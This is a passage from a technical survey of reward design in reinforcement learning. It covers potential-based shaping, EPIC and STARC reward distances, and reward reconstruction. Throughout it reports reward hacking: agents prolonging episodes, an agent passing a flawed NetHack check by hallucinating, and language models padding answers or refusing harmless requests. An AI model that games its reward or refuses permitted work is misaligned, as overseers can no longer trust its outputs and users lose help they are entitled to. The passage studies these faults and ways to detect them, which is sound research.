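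With this potential, the outer loop found agents that commit sooner to a machine that pays out, and it still reached the best strategy. When the researchers gave the same count directly as a bonus, the outer loop settled on agents that never leave a machine once it has paid out. If an agent's first pull pays out, there is a 10% chance that it has found the worse machine, and the bonus rewards it for staying there regardless of later results.

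Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a stricter condition. The agent there looks for a policy that does well within an episode, while the history runs on from one episode to the next. For an episode of $N$ steps starting at training step $t$,

$$\text{shaped return} = \text{real return} - \phi(h_t) + \gamma^N \phi(h_{t+N})$$

The last term depends on what the agent does, so a policy can gain by raising $\phi$ instead of doing the task. PBIM removes this term by cancelling all bonuses at the end of the episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

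The theorem instead requires that the potential $\phi$ never falls and has an upper limit. It must therefore level off at some point in training, after which no policy can gain more than a small $\varepsilon$ by raising it. A policy that maximises the shaped return is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible real return. The theorem does not bound how long this takes, and an agent may still be trying to increase $\phi$ when its training ends.

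One test had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. An agent that used the number of different levers it had tried so far as its potential tried more of them and still ended up pulling the rewarding lever every time. An agent with an entropy bonus kept going back to levers that gave no reward.

The larger test was Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley and loses a point on every step until it gets out. The car's distance from the bottom seems like a natural hint.

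- As a plain bonus, this distance got the car further up early in training. The agent then learned to avoid the goal, because an episode that goes on longer pays more.
- As an ordinary potential, it was safe but did not help, possibly because the car has to roll back to gain speed and pays for doing so.
- With the greatest distance so far as the potential, rolling back costs nothing. The agent learned to reach the goal sooner and kept doing so.

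The greatest distance so far depends on more than the current state, so the 1999 form could not have used it.

Prediction error goes up and down, so it does not meet the condition. Lidayan and colleagues split it into two parts that leave the best policy unchanged. One is an ordinary potential, the error of a fixed network on the current state, and the other is a history potential, the best accuracy the agent's prediction model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. In an eight-state world with a television, an agent with a strong enough prediction-error bonus learned to watch static and earned almost no real reward. An agent with the converted bonus found the real reward sooner than one with no bonus. However, each conversion takes thought, and this test used a very small world.

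### Constraining the policy instead of the bonus

A designer can also leave the bonus as it is and restrict the policy. Chen and colleagues, whose method trains a policy on the mixed reward alongside one on the objective alone, derive it from a constrained problem. With $J$ for expected return,

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_{\text{mixed}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{objective}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{objective}}(\pi')$$

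An exact solution would preserve the objective completely, since the bonus could only choose among policies that are already optimal on it. But nobody knows the maximum on the right in advance, so the method uses the objective-only policy's return as a stand-in. The mixed policy trains on $(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{objective}} + r_{\text{intrinsic}}$, and a step size $\beta$ controls the updates to $\alpha$:

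$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta \big( J_{\text{objective}}(\pi_{\text{mixed}}) - J_{\text{objective}}(\pi_{\text{objective}}) \big)$$

If the mixed policy earns 80 points and the other earns 100, $\alpha$ rises by $20\beta$, which gives the objective more weight. The program estimates this difference using experience from one policy at a time, which is reasonable only while the two policies stay similar.

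Chen and colleagues tested the method with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games and estimated how likely a run with one method was to beat a run with another. The plain bonus beat no bonus with probability 0.49, no better than chance. The constrained version beat no bonus with probability 0.65 and beat a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule with probability 0.59. One reason may be that exploration is useful at different times in different games. In most games $\alpha$ rose during training, but in Carnival it fell late in training, and the score then jumped.

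On a sample of games, the method also did better than RND whose weight was tuned separately for each game. With a different bonus, based on prediction error, the gains were less consistent, and the best settings may depend on the bonus.

This evidence is broader than the evidence for any of the potential-based methods, but the guarantee no longer holds because the stand-in can be far below the true maximum.

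### Limited agents

All of these proofs compare policies by their full return, but a bounded agent may never find the policy with the highest return. Whether an invariant reward can help such an agent depends on what limits the agent.

If the agent can't see far enough ahead, a potential can help a great deal, as it did for the myopic forager. For an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead, the added rewards come to $\gamma^k \Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_0)$, which amounts to a guess about what lies beyond its horizon. A bad guess does harm. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the best $k$-step plan under the shaped reward falls short of the best possible return by at most

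$$2\gamma^k \left( \phi_{\max} + R_{\max}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the largest sizes of the potential and of the objective's reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both equal to 1, this is about 0.1 for an agent that looks 50 steps ahead and about 7 for one that looks 10 steps ahead. Returns here can only lie between −10 and 10, so the second agent has little protection. The same shaping that leaves an unlimited planner's choices alone can steer a short-sighted one either way.

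A potential over states can't bring a lasting improvement if the agent's beliefs are wrong. Potentials cancel in the futures a faulty model predicts just as they do in real ones, so even with a potential, Sorg and colleagues' worm-eating agent would have kept checking the same empty corridor.

A short lifetime raises a similar problem. Sorg's agents that lived for 20,000 steps did best with a reward that punished fishing, the outcome the designer valued most. A potential-based reward can speed up or slow down learning to fish, but it can't make fishing the worse choice over the long run.

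The designer of a bounded agent may therefore have to choose between a reward that is safe in every environment and one that helps a particular agent in particular environments. The second kind can help far more, as it did with the worms, but only testing can show whether it is safe, and the result may not hold for a better agent or a new environment. Such changes affect potential-based shaping much less, because its proof does not depend on how the environment works or what the objective is.

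### A correct objective that stays in place

The proofs show that the best policy stays the same under whatever reward stands in for the objective, even if that reward is mistaken. Forbes and colleagues say that their work mainly concerns cases where the objective's reward is precisely known and accessible. The NetHack check that accepted a hallucinated oracle was not such a reward. If hallucinating is the best policy under that check, it remains the best after any potential-based addition. A potential that helped the agent learn to survive longer could even have led it to hallucinate sooner.

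The agent must also keep receiving the objective's reward. If that reward stops, a potential-based reward gives every policy the same return from a given start, and an agent that learns well enough will find that its actions don't affect its return. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agents kept seeking green squares after their caregiver left only because their internal reward could reward that behavior by itself. The same limit applies to language models that train on their own confidence, because their training reward has no objective term for a potential to preserve.

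An unchanged optimum also doesn't determine which policy an agent learns. The CoinRun agent trained on exactly the right reward and still learned to run to the wall. When several policies tie on the objective, a potential leaves them tied, but it can change which one the agent settles on by changing what the agent tries first. In experiments by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, agents also moved differently when trained with bonuses in provably safe forms.

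## Inspecting a learned reward

A potential-based reward comes with a proof, but most learned rewards do not, so a designer has to examine them to find out what they encourage. How much the designer can learn depends on what they have access to. They can read code line by line, but they can only query a neural network and sometimes compare it with a second reward. If the reward itself is missing, they have to infer it from the agent's behaviour.

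### Reading a formula

Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, evolved rewards as short formulas. Each has at most three layers of operations from a fixed list that includes sums, cosines, minimums and an if-then gate. They print one for PixelCopter, a game in which a helicopter must avoid the floor, the ceiling and a series of blocks. It uses 22 operations, whereas the curiosity bonus they compared it with uses networks with 5,634 parameters. They say only that the formula appears to rely on trigonometric functions of positions, and don't claim that it is interpretable.

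Working through the code shows that it doesn't. If $a$ is the number that stands for the agent's action, the reward is

$$r = \min\!\left(\frac{a}{10},\, z\right), \qquad z = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 = x_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nearly all the operations go into $x_1$ and $x_2$. But $x_1$ is minus an absolute value, so it is never positive, and $x_2$ is either $a^2$ or a number no smaller than 0.1, so it is never negative. They can be equal only if both are zero. That requires $a = 0$, which makes the reward 0. In every other case $z$ is 0, so the whole formula reduces to

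$$r = \min\!\left(\frac{a}{10},\, 0\right)$$

The blocks, the ceiling and the helicopter's position have no effect on this reward. If the game numbers its actions from 0, as is usual, the reward is always zero. If one action has a negative number, the reward penalises that action in every state.

Agents trained only on evolved formulas nevertheless reached the top score on PixelCopter. They may have learned from another formula in the population. Selection may also explain much of the result, because the system ranks its agents by the game's real score and picks the best. The high scores did not reveal that this formula's output depends only on $a$, but a few lines of algebra do. To check the algebra, a designer can run the function on thousands of random states and confirm that only $a$ changes the result.

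A reward function's code shows what each event earns, but not which behaviour earns the most. In Booth and colleagues' study, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is easy to understand, yet its fault appeared only in some layouts. A reward program can also rely on a check that the reader assumes is correct, as the reward for finding the oracle in NetHack did.

### Probing a reward network

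A designer can inspect a reward network by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs, even though it has no readable code. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to reproduce a known reward and then tried to work out what the networks had learned.

In one test, an agent moved around a grid with a goal in one of two corners and earned 1 for reaching it. The reward network received images from before and after each step. Michaud and colleagues first made a *saliency map*, which marks the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. Almost all of these pixels were in the second image. The correct rule also needs the first image, because the agent covers the goal when it gets there. The map therefore suggested that the network had learned a different rule, giving 0 if a goal was visible after the step and 1 otherwise.

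They checked this with images that would never occur in the original grid.

| Image after the step | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent on one | 1 | A large negative number |

Although the network had learned the wrong rule, agents trained on its output in the next test, a grid with two goals, did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network gave about 0 at a goal and slightly less everywhere else, which was enough to guide them. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail completely if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would go to that object instead.

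The result was similar in Seaquest, an Atari game. The network predicted points mainly from the score on the screen. Hiding the score made its output much noisier, yet an agent trained on that output still did roughly as well. Saliency maps can therefore show which changes will alter a reward's output, but not whether they will change the agent's behaviour.

To check a reward that depends on the agent's whole history, the designer has to construct histories instead of images. Zheng and colleagues check rewards this way by picturing them in individual lifetimes, but this covers only the histories that someone thought to try.

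### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the designer also has a reference reward, such as the objective used to select the learned one, they can compare the two directly. One way is to train an agent on each reward and compare the results, as Bolouri and colleagues' cross-fitness matrix does for whole populations. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note two problems with this approach. Training can fail even when the reward is good, and a bad reward can look good in the environment used for the comparison. For example, suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either reward. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent with the learned reward goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

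Their alternative, the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* or EPIC distance, needs no training. It first puts each reward into a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random. If someone raises the potential of $s'$, the first term goes up and the average reward for leaving $s'$ goes down by enough to cancel it. The distance then depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms, which ignores their scale:

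$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

For example, suppose a forager is either beside a box or away from it, and can move or stay at each step. The designer wants it beside the box. Reward 1 gives 1 for every step that ends beside the box. Reward 2 is twice Reward 1 plus a shaping term whose potential is 10 beside the box and 0 away from it, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Reward 3 gives 1 only when the forager arrives at the box.

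| Step | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Standard form of 1 | Standard form of 2 | Standard form of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away, stays away | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.275 |
| Away, goes to the box | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.275 |
| Beside the box, leaves | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.225 |
| Beside the box, stays | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.225 |

In Reward 2, the average reward is 5.5 for a step that starts away from the box, −4.5 for a step that starts beside it, and 0.5 overall. The standard form for going to the box is therefore 11 − 0.9 × 4.5 − 5.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The standard form of Reward 2 is twice that of Reward 1, so the distance between them is 0, even though their raw numbers differ by as much as 10. Rewards 1 and 3 differ by 1 on only one kind of step, but the distance between them is 0.67. Under Reward 3, the best policy is to repeatedly leave the box and come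 back.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which here means the return an agent loses on one reward by following the best policy for the other. The limit holds whatever the environment's dynamics, but it is loose:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

$K$ measures how much more often the best policies make some transition than the comparison samples it. With 10 states, 4 actions and uniform sampling, $K$ can be as high as 400. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and every reward is 1 or −1, regret can never exceed 20, so the theorem gives a tighter bound only when the distance is below about 0.0003.

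Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the dynamics of a particular environment to get a tighter result. Their standard form also removes differences that average out. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both is worth the same as 2 in one and 0 in the other. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the expected returns under the two rewards, and suppose that an agent switches from policy $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ because the second reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly. Then for some constant $U$,

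$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

A lower bound of the same form also holds, with a smaller constant, and at least one such switch reaches it. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. EPIC lacks this guarantee because its bound grows with the size of the reward values, which shaping can increase without changing the difference in return between the best and worst policies.

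Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.78 for a variant called DARD, and 0.86 for a STARC distance of the same general type. However, a STARC distance holds for only one set of dynamics, so the designer has to recompute it when the environment changes. EPIC avoids this by including transitions that never happen, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which introduced DARD, argues that a learned reward may give inaccurate values for those transitions.

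Sampling also adds error. Using a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of itself, although the true distance was 0. They estimated distances of 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite reward. These estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but a designer who saw only the first estimate would have concluded that the rewards were different.

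### Why a good intrinsic reward can be far away

These distances compare rewards by what an agent could do under them, but an intrinsic reward exists because a particular agent can't do all of it. In the corridor with the empty box, the three policies bring 500, 0 and 100 meals, and the mixed reward with a weight of 2 gives them 1,500, 1,980 and 300. Gleave and colleagues also describe a simpler distance that applies their formula for $D$ to such totals. Here that distance is 0.69, close to the 0.71 of an unrelated reward. Yet the myopic forager does as well as possible when it trains on this reward, and poorly when it trains on the objective itself, whose distance is 0.

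The lower bound in *STARC* is consistent with this. It implies that if a learned reward is far from the designer's, some harmful change of policy would increase the learned reward, but not that a given agent will ever find that change. A large distance is therefore a reason to test the reward on the agent that will use it, and to test again if the agent improves. A small distance rules out serious harm from optimising the reward, but it doesn't show that a limited agent can learn from that reward.

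### Low error and high regret

Designers often check a learned reward by its average error on a set of examples, but this can be misleading once an agent optimises the reward. Suppose a learned reward is correct everywhere except in one empty room, where it gives 1 per step instead of 0. One in 10,000 example steps is in that room, so the average error is 0.0001. The best policy elsewhere earns 0.5 per step, so an agent trained on the learned reward moves into the empty room and stays there, where the correct reward is 0.

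What matters is how much more often the agent visits a place than the examples do. If $C$ is the largest such ratio,

$$\text{average error on the agent's path} \le C \times \text{average error on the examples}$$

Here $C$ is 10,000, so the limit is 1, which equals the error the agent meets. If at least 1% of the example steps had been in each room, the same average error of 0.0001 would have allowed an error of at most 0.01 in any room, and a regret of at most 0.02 per step. Low average error guarantees low regret only if the examples include enough steps everywhere that optimisation might take the agent.

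Gleave and colleagues built a reward to exploit this gap. Their agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. The "Mirage" reward equals the true reward except near one spot, where it gives more than the goal does. That spot is across the wall from the agent, away from the best route to the goal. They measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward using steps from an expert, random movement and a mixture of the two, then trained new agents.

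| Reward | Distance, expert steps | Distance, random steps | Distance, mixture | New agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to true rewards | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.00005 | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's steps, Mirage is indistinguishable from the true reward, and on random steps it looks better than either of the learned rewards that worked. Its flaw shows up only on a mixture of the two, because the expert's steps lead around the wall and the random steps then stray from the goal.

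The same condition appears in recent theory about language models. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the harm from a faulty reward model using the reward model's error on its training data and a coefficient for how far the trained model's answers have moved from that data. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related bound and uses it to choose which answers to label. The labels should cover answers both from a model trained on the surrogate reward and from models between that one and the model that training on the true reward would produce.

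*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* limits how far a policy is optimised for an imperfect reward, without trying to correct the remaining error. In a wide range of environments, training on such a reward often raised the true return at first and then lowered it. The paper derives a rule for stopping training early enough to avoid the decline.

### Training a new agent on the same reward

A designer can look for such errors by freezing the learned reward and training a new agent on it. In the maze with the wall, Gleave and colleagues also tested two rewards inferred from expert demonstrations. The agents trained alongside these rewards got returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 from training on the true reward. New agents trained on the frozen rewards got −27.3 and −30.7.

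McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the cause. They fitted rewards to preferences between short clips of a simulated running robot, and varied how long the robot trained between rounds of collecting clips. With more training, the original robot ran better, but new robots trained on its reward ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled robot produces almost only clips of good running, so the reward is fitted to few examples of the stumbling that beginners do.

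In a second test, agents earned reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents rarely left that room, and a single reward network sometimes gave high values outside it by accident. New agents trained on a single network's reward were unpredictable, and many earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks partly cancelled the accidental high values, and every new agent trained on the average did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the difference.

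Zheng and colleagues' 2020 method has this test built in, because every lifetime starts with a random policy, but their 2018 method does not.

### Reconstructing a reward from behaviour

Sometimes a designer has a trained language model but not the reward that trained it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, try to recover that reward by comparing the model's answers with those of the same model before training. They assume that training maximised a reward $R$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. The trained model $\pi_E$ then satisfies

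$$R(x,\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each question } x$$

where $\tau$ is an answer. If $\beta$ is 1 and training made one answer four times as likely and left another unchanged, the first has a reward higher by $\log 4$, or about 1.4.

They train a separate network to estimate $R$. Given five answers to the same question, one from the trained model and four from the original, the network has to score the trained model's answer highest. They then break the network's last internal layer into a sum of simpler features using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each input with a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature adds a known amount to the reward. Finally, they flag the features whose contribution is at least two standard deviations above normal on example answers that exploit the reward.

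They first applied the method to models trained on five known rewards. The reconstructed reward ranked answers much as the known one did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. (Their introduction mistakenly gives 0.89 as the minimum.) A new model trained on the reconstruction was almost as good as the original, winning 46% to 49% of direct comparisons.

They then tested whether the flagged features could detect three kinds of reward hacking. Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen hacked answer ranks above an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

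| Kind of reward hacking | Flagged features | Reward used in training | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an imperfect copy of a known reward | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Padding answers to make them longer | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The method flagged 22 features for padding in four groups, including restating the same point and adding needless caveats. Retraining with a penalty on flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

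The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hacking it is meant to find, so it is better at explaining a known fault than discovering a new one. It also examines a separate network trained on the language model's answers, so it does not inspect the language model's own activations. Its features describe what training made more likely, which may differ from anything the language model itself represents as a goal.

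Another problem with reconstructing a reward from behaviour is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. Beigi and colleagues prove that their reward is unique up to a constant for each question, but only if the trained model is exactly optimal for its penalised reward and the designer has enough answers to know the model's probabilities. Even then, the proof covers only the questions that were asked. If longer answers to those questions were also better, a reward for length and a reward for quality could explain the change in the model's behaviour equally well. Without a penalty, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy is optimal under it.

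Reconstruction can also recover the wrong reward when the agent learned the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent's runs in the training levels fit a reward for the coin and a reward for the end wall equally well, but its runs in the test levels fit only the reward for the wall. The test runs give the designer important information about the agent's goal, but a reward reconstructed from them would not match the training reward.

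### Treating a reward as evidence

All these methods leave the designer unsure about some situations. *Inverse Reward Design*, which introduced the robot that mistakes lava for safe ground, gives the robot that uncertainty too. The robot treats its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and takes into account where the designer tested it. If $\tilde r$ is the reward the designer wrote, $r^*$ the true objective and $\tilde M$ the training environment, the paper assumes that

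$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta \cdot \text{expected true return of the behaviour that } \tilde r \text{ produces in } \tilde M\big)$$

A higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible objective. The evidence supports two objectives equally if they would reward the same behaviour to the same extent in the training environment, even if they differ greatly in other environments.

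Suppose each lava square might be worth −10, 0 or 10. The training environment had no lava, so each value keeps a probability of one third. The robot can now cross three squares of lava or take a detour worth −8. A robot that maximises expected reward crosses the lava, because its expected value is 0. A robot that prepares for the worst takes the detour, because crossing could be worth −30. To be safe, the robot therefore has to be cautious as well as uncertain, but the same caution would make it avoid three squares of gold if gold had also been missing from training.

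The paper tested a cautious robot in grids where 5% of the squares were lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. When lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to another, the robot still avoided it by heading for a target that both sensors recognised. The robot did nearly as well when it received 50 raw measurements of each square and the designer had fitted a reward to them. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target before the robot could consider the risk.

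To plan cautiously, the robot also needs a baseline to compare outcomes against, because adding a constant to a reward changes the worst case without changing what the designer prefers. The average outcome in the training environment worked best among the baselines tested in the paper, and it leads the robot to fall back on familiar behaviour.

Later research has pursued parts of this idea. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a way to train for the worst case among possible true rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to learn a correction that is added to the designer's reward. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy, new agents trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally. But the correction is safest when new agents train for as many steps as the agents that were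 used to learn it, so it too depends on the conditions in which it was selected.

Nobody in this line of work has applied inverse reward design to a meta-learned reward, and doing so would require several changes. The inverse reward design formula assumes that the designer chose a reward for a nearly optimal agent. A search like Singh and colleagues' finds a reward for an agent with particular limits, so the calculation would have to use that agent's behaviour. Otherwise, applying it to Sorg's reward for short-lived agents would lead to the wrong inference that the designer disliked fish.

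The calculation also has to compare the chosen reward with the alternatives, which normally requires solving a planning problem for each one. A search over rewards makes this easier because it has already trained agents on the alternatives. Those agents learned only from their candidate rewards, so a designer who recorded their behavior could score the same records under any number of possible objectives. A gradient method doesn't produce such records because it follows a single path through the space of rewards.

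The experiments in *Inverse Reward Design* used weighted sums of at most a few dozen features as rewards. A recurrent network that responds to an agent's whole history is far more complicated, and the method can't find the true objective unless the designer's list of possibilities includes something close to it. The designer would also need to record which environments the search used, and the agent would need a way to act on its uncertainty, such as asking a person or keeping to familiar behaviour. That last requirement conflicts with a reward for exploration, which encourages the agent to go where the evidence about the objective is weakest.
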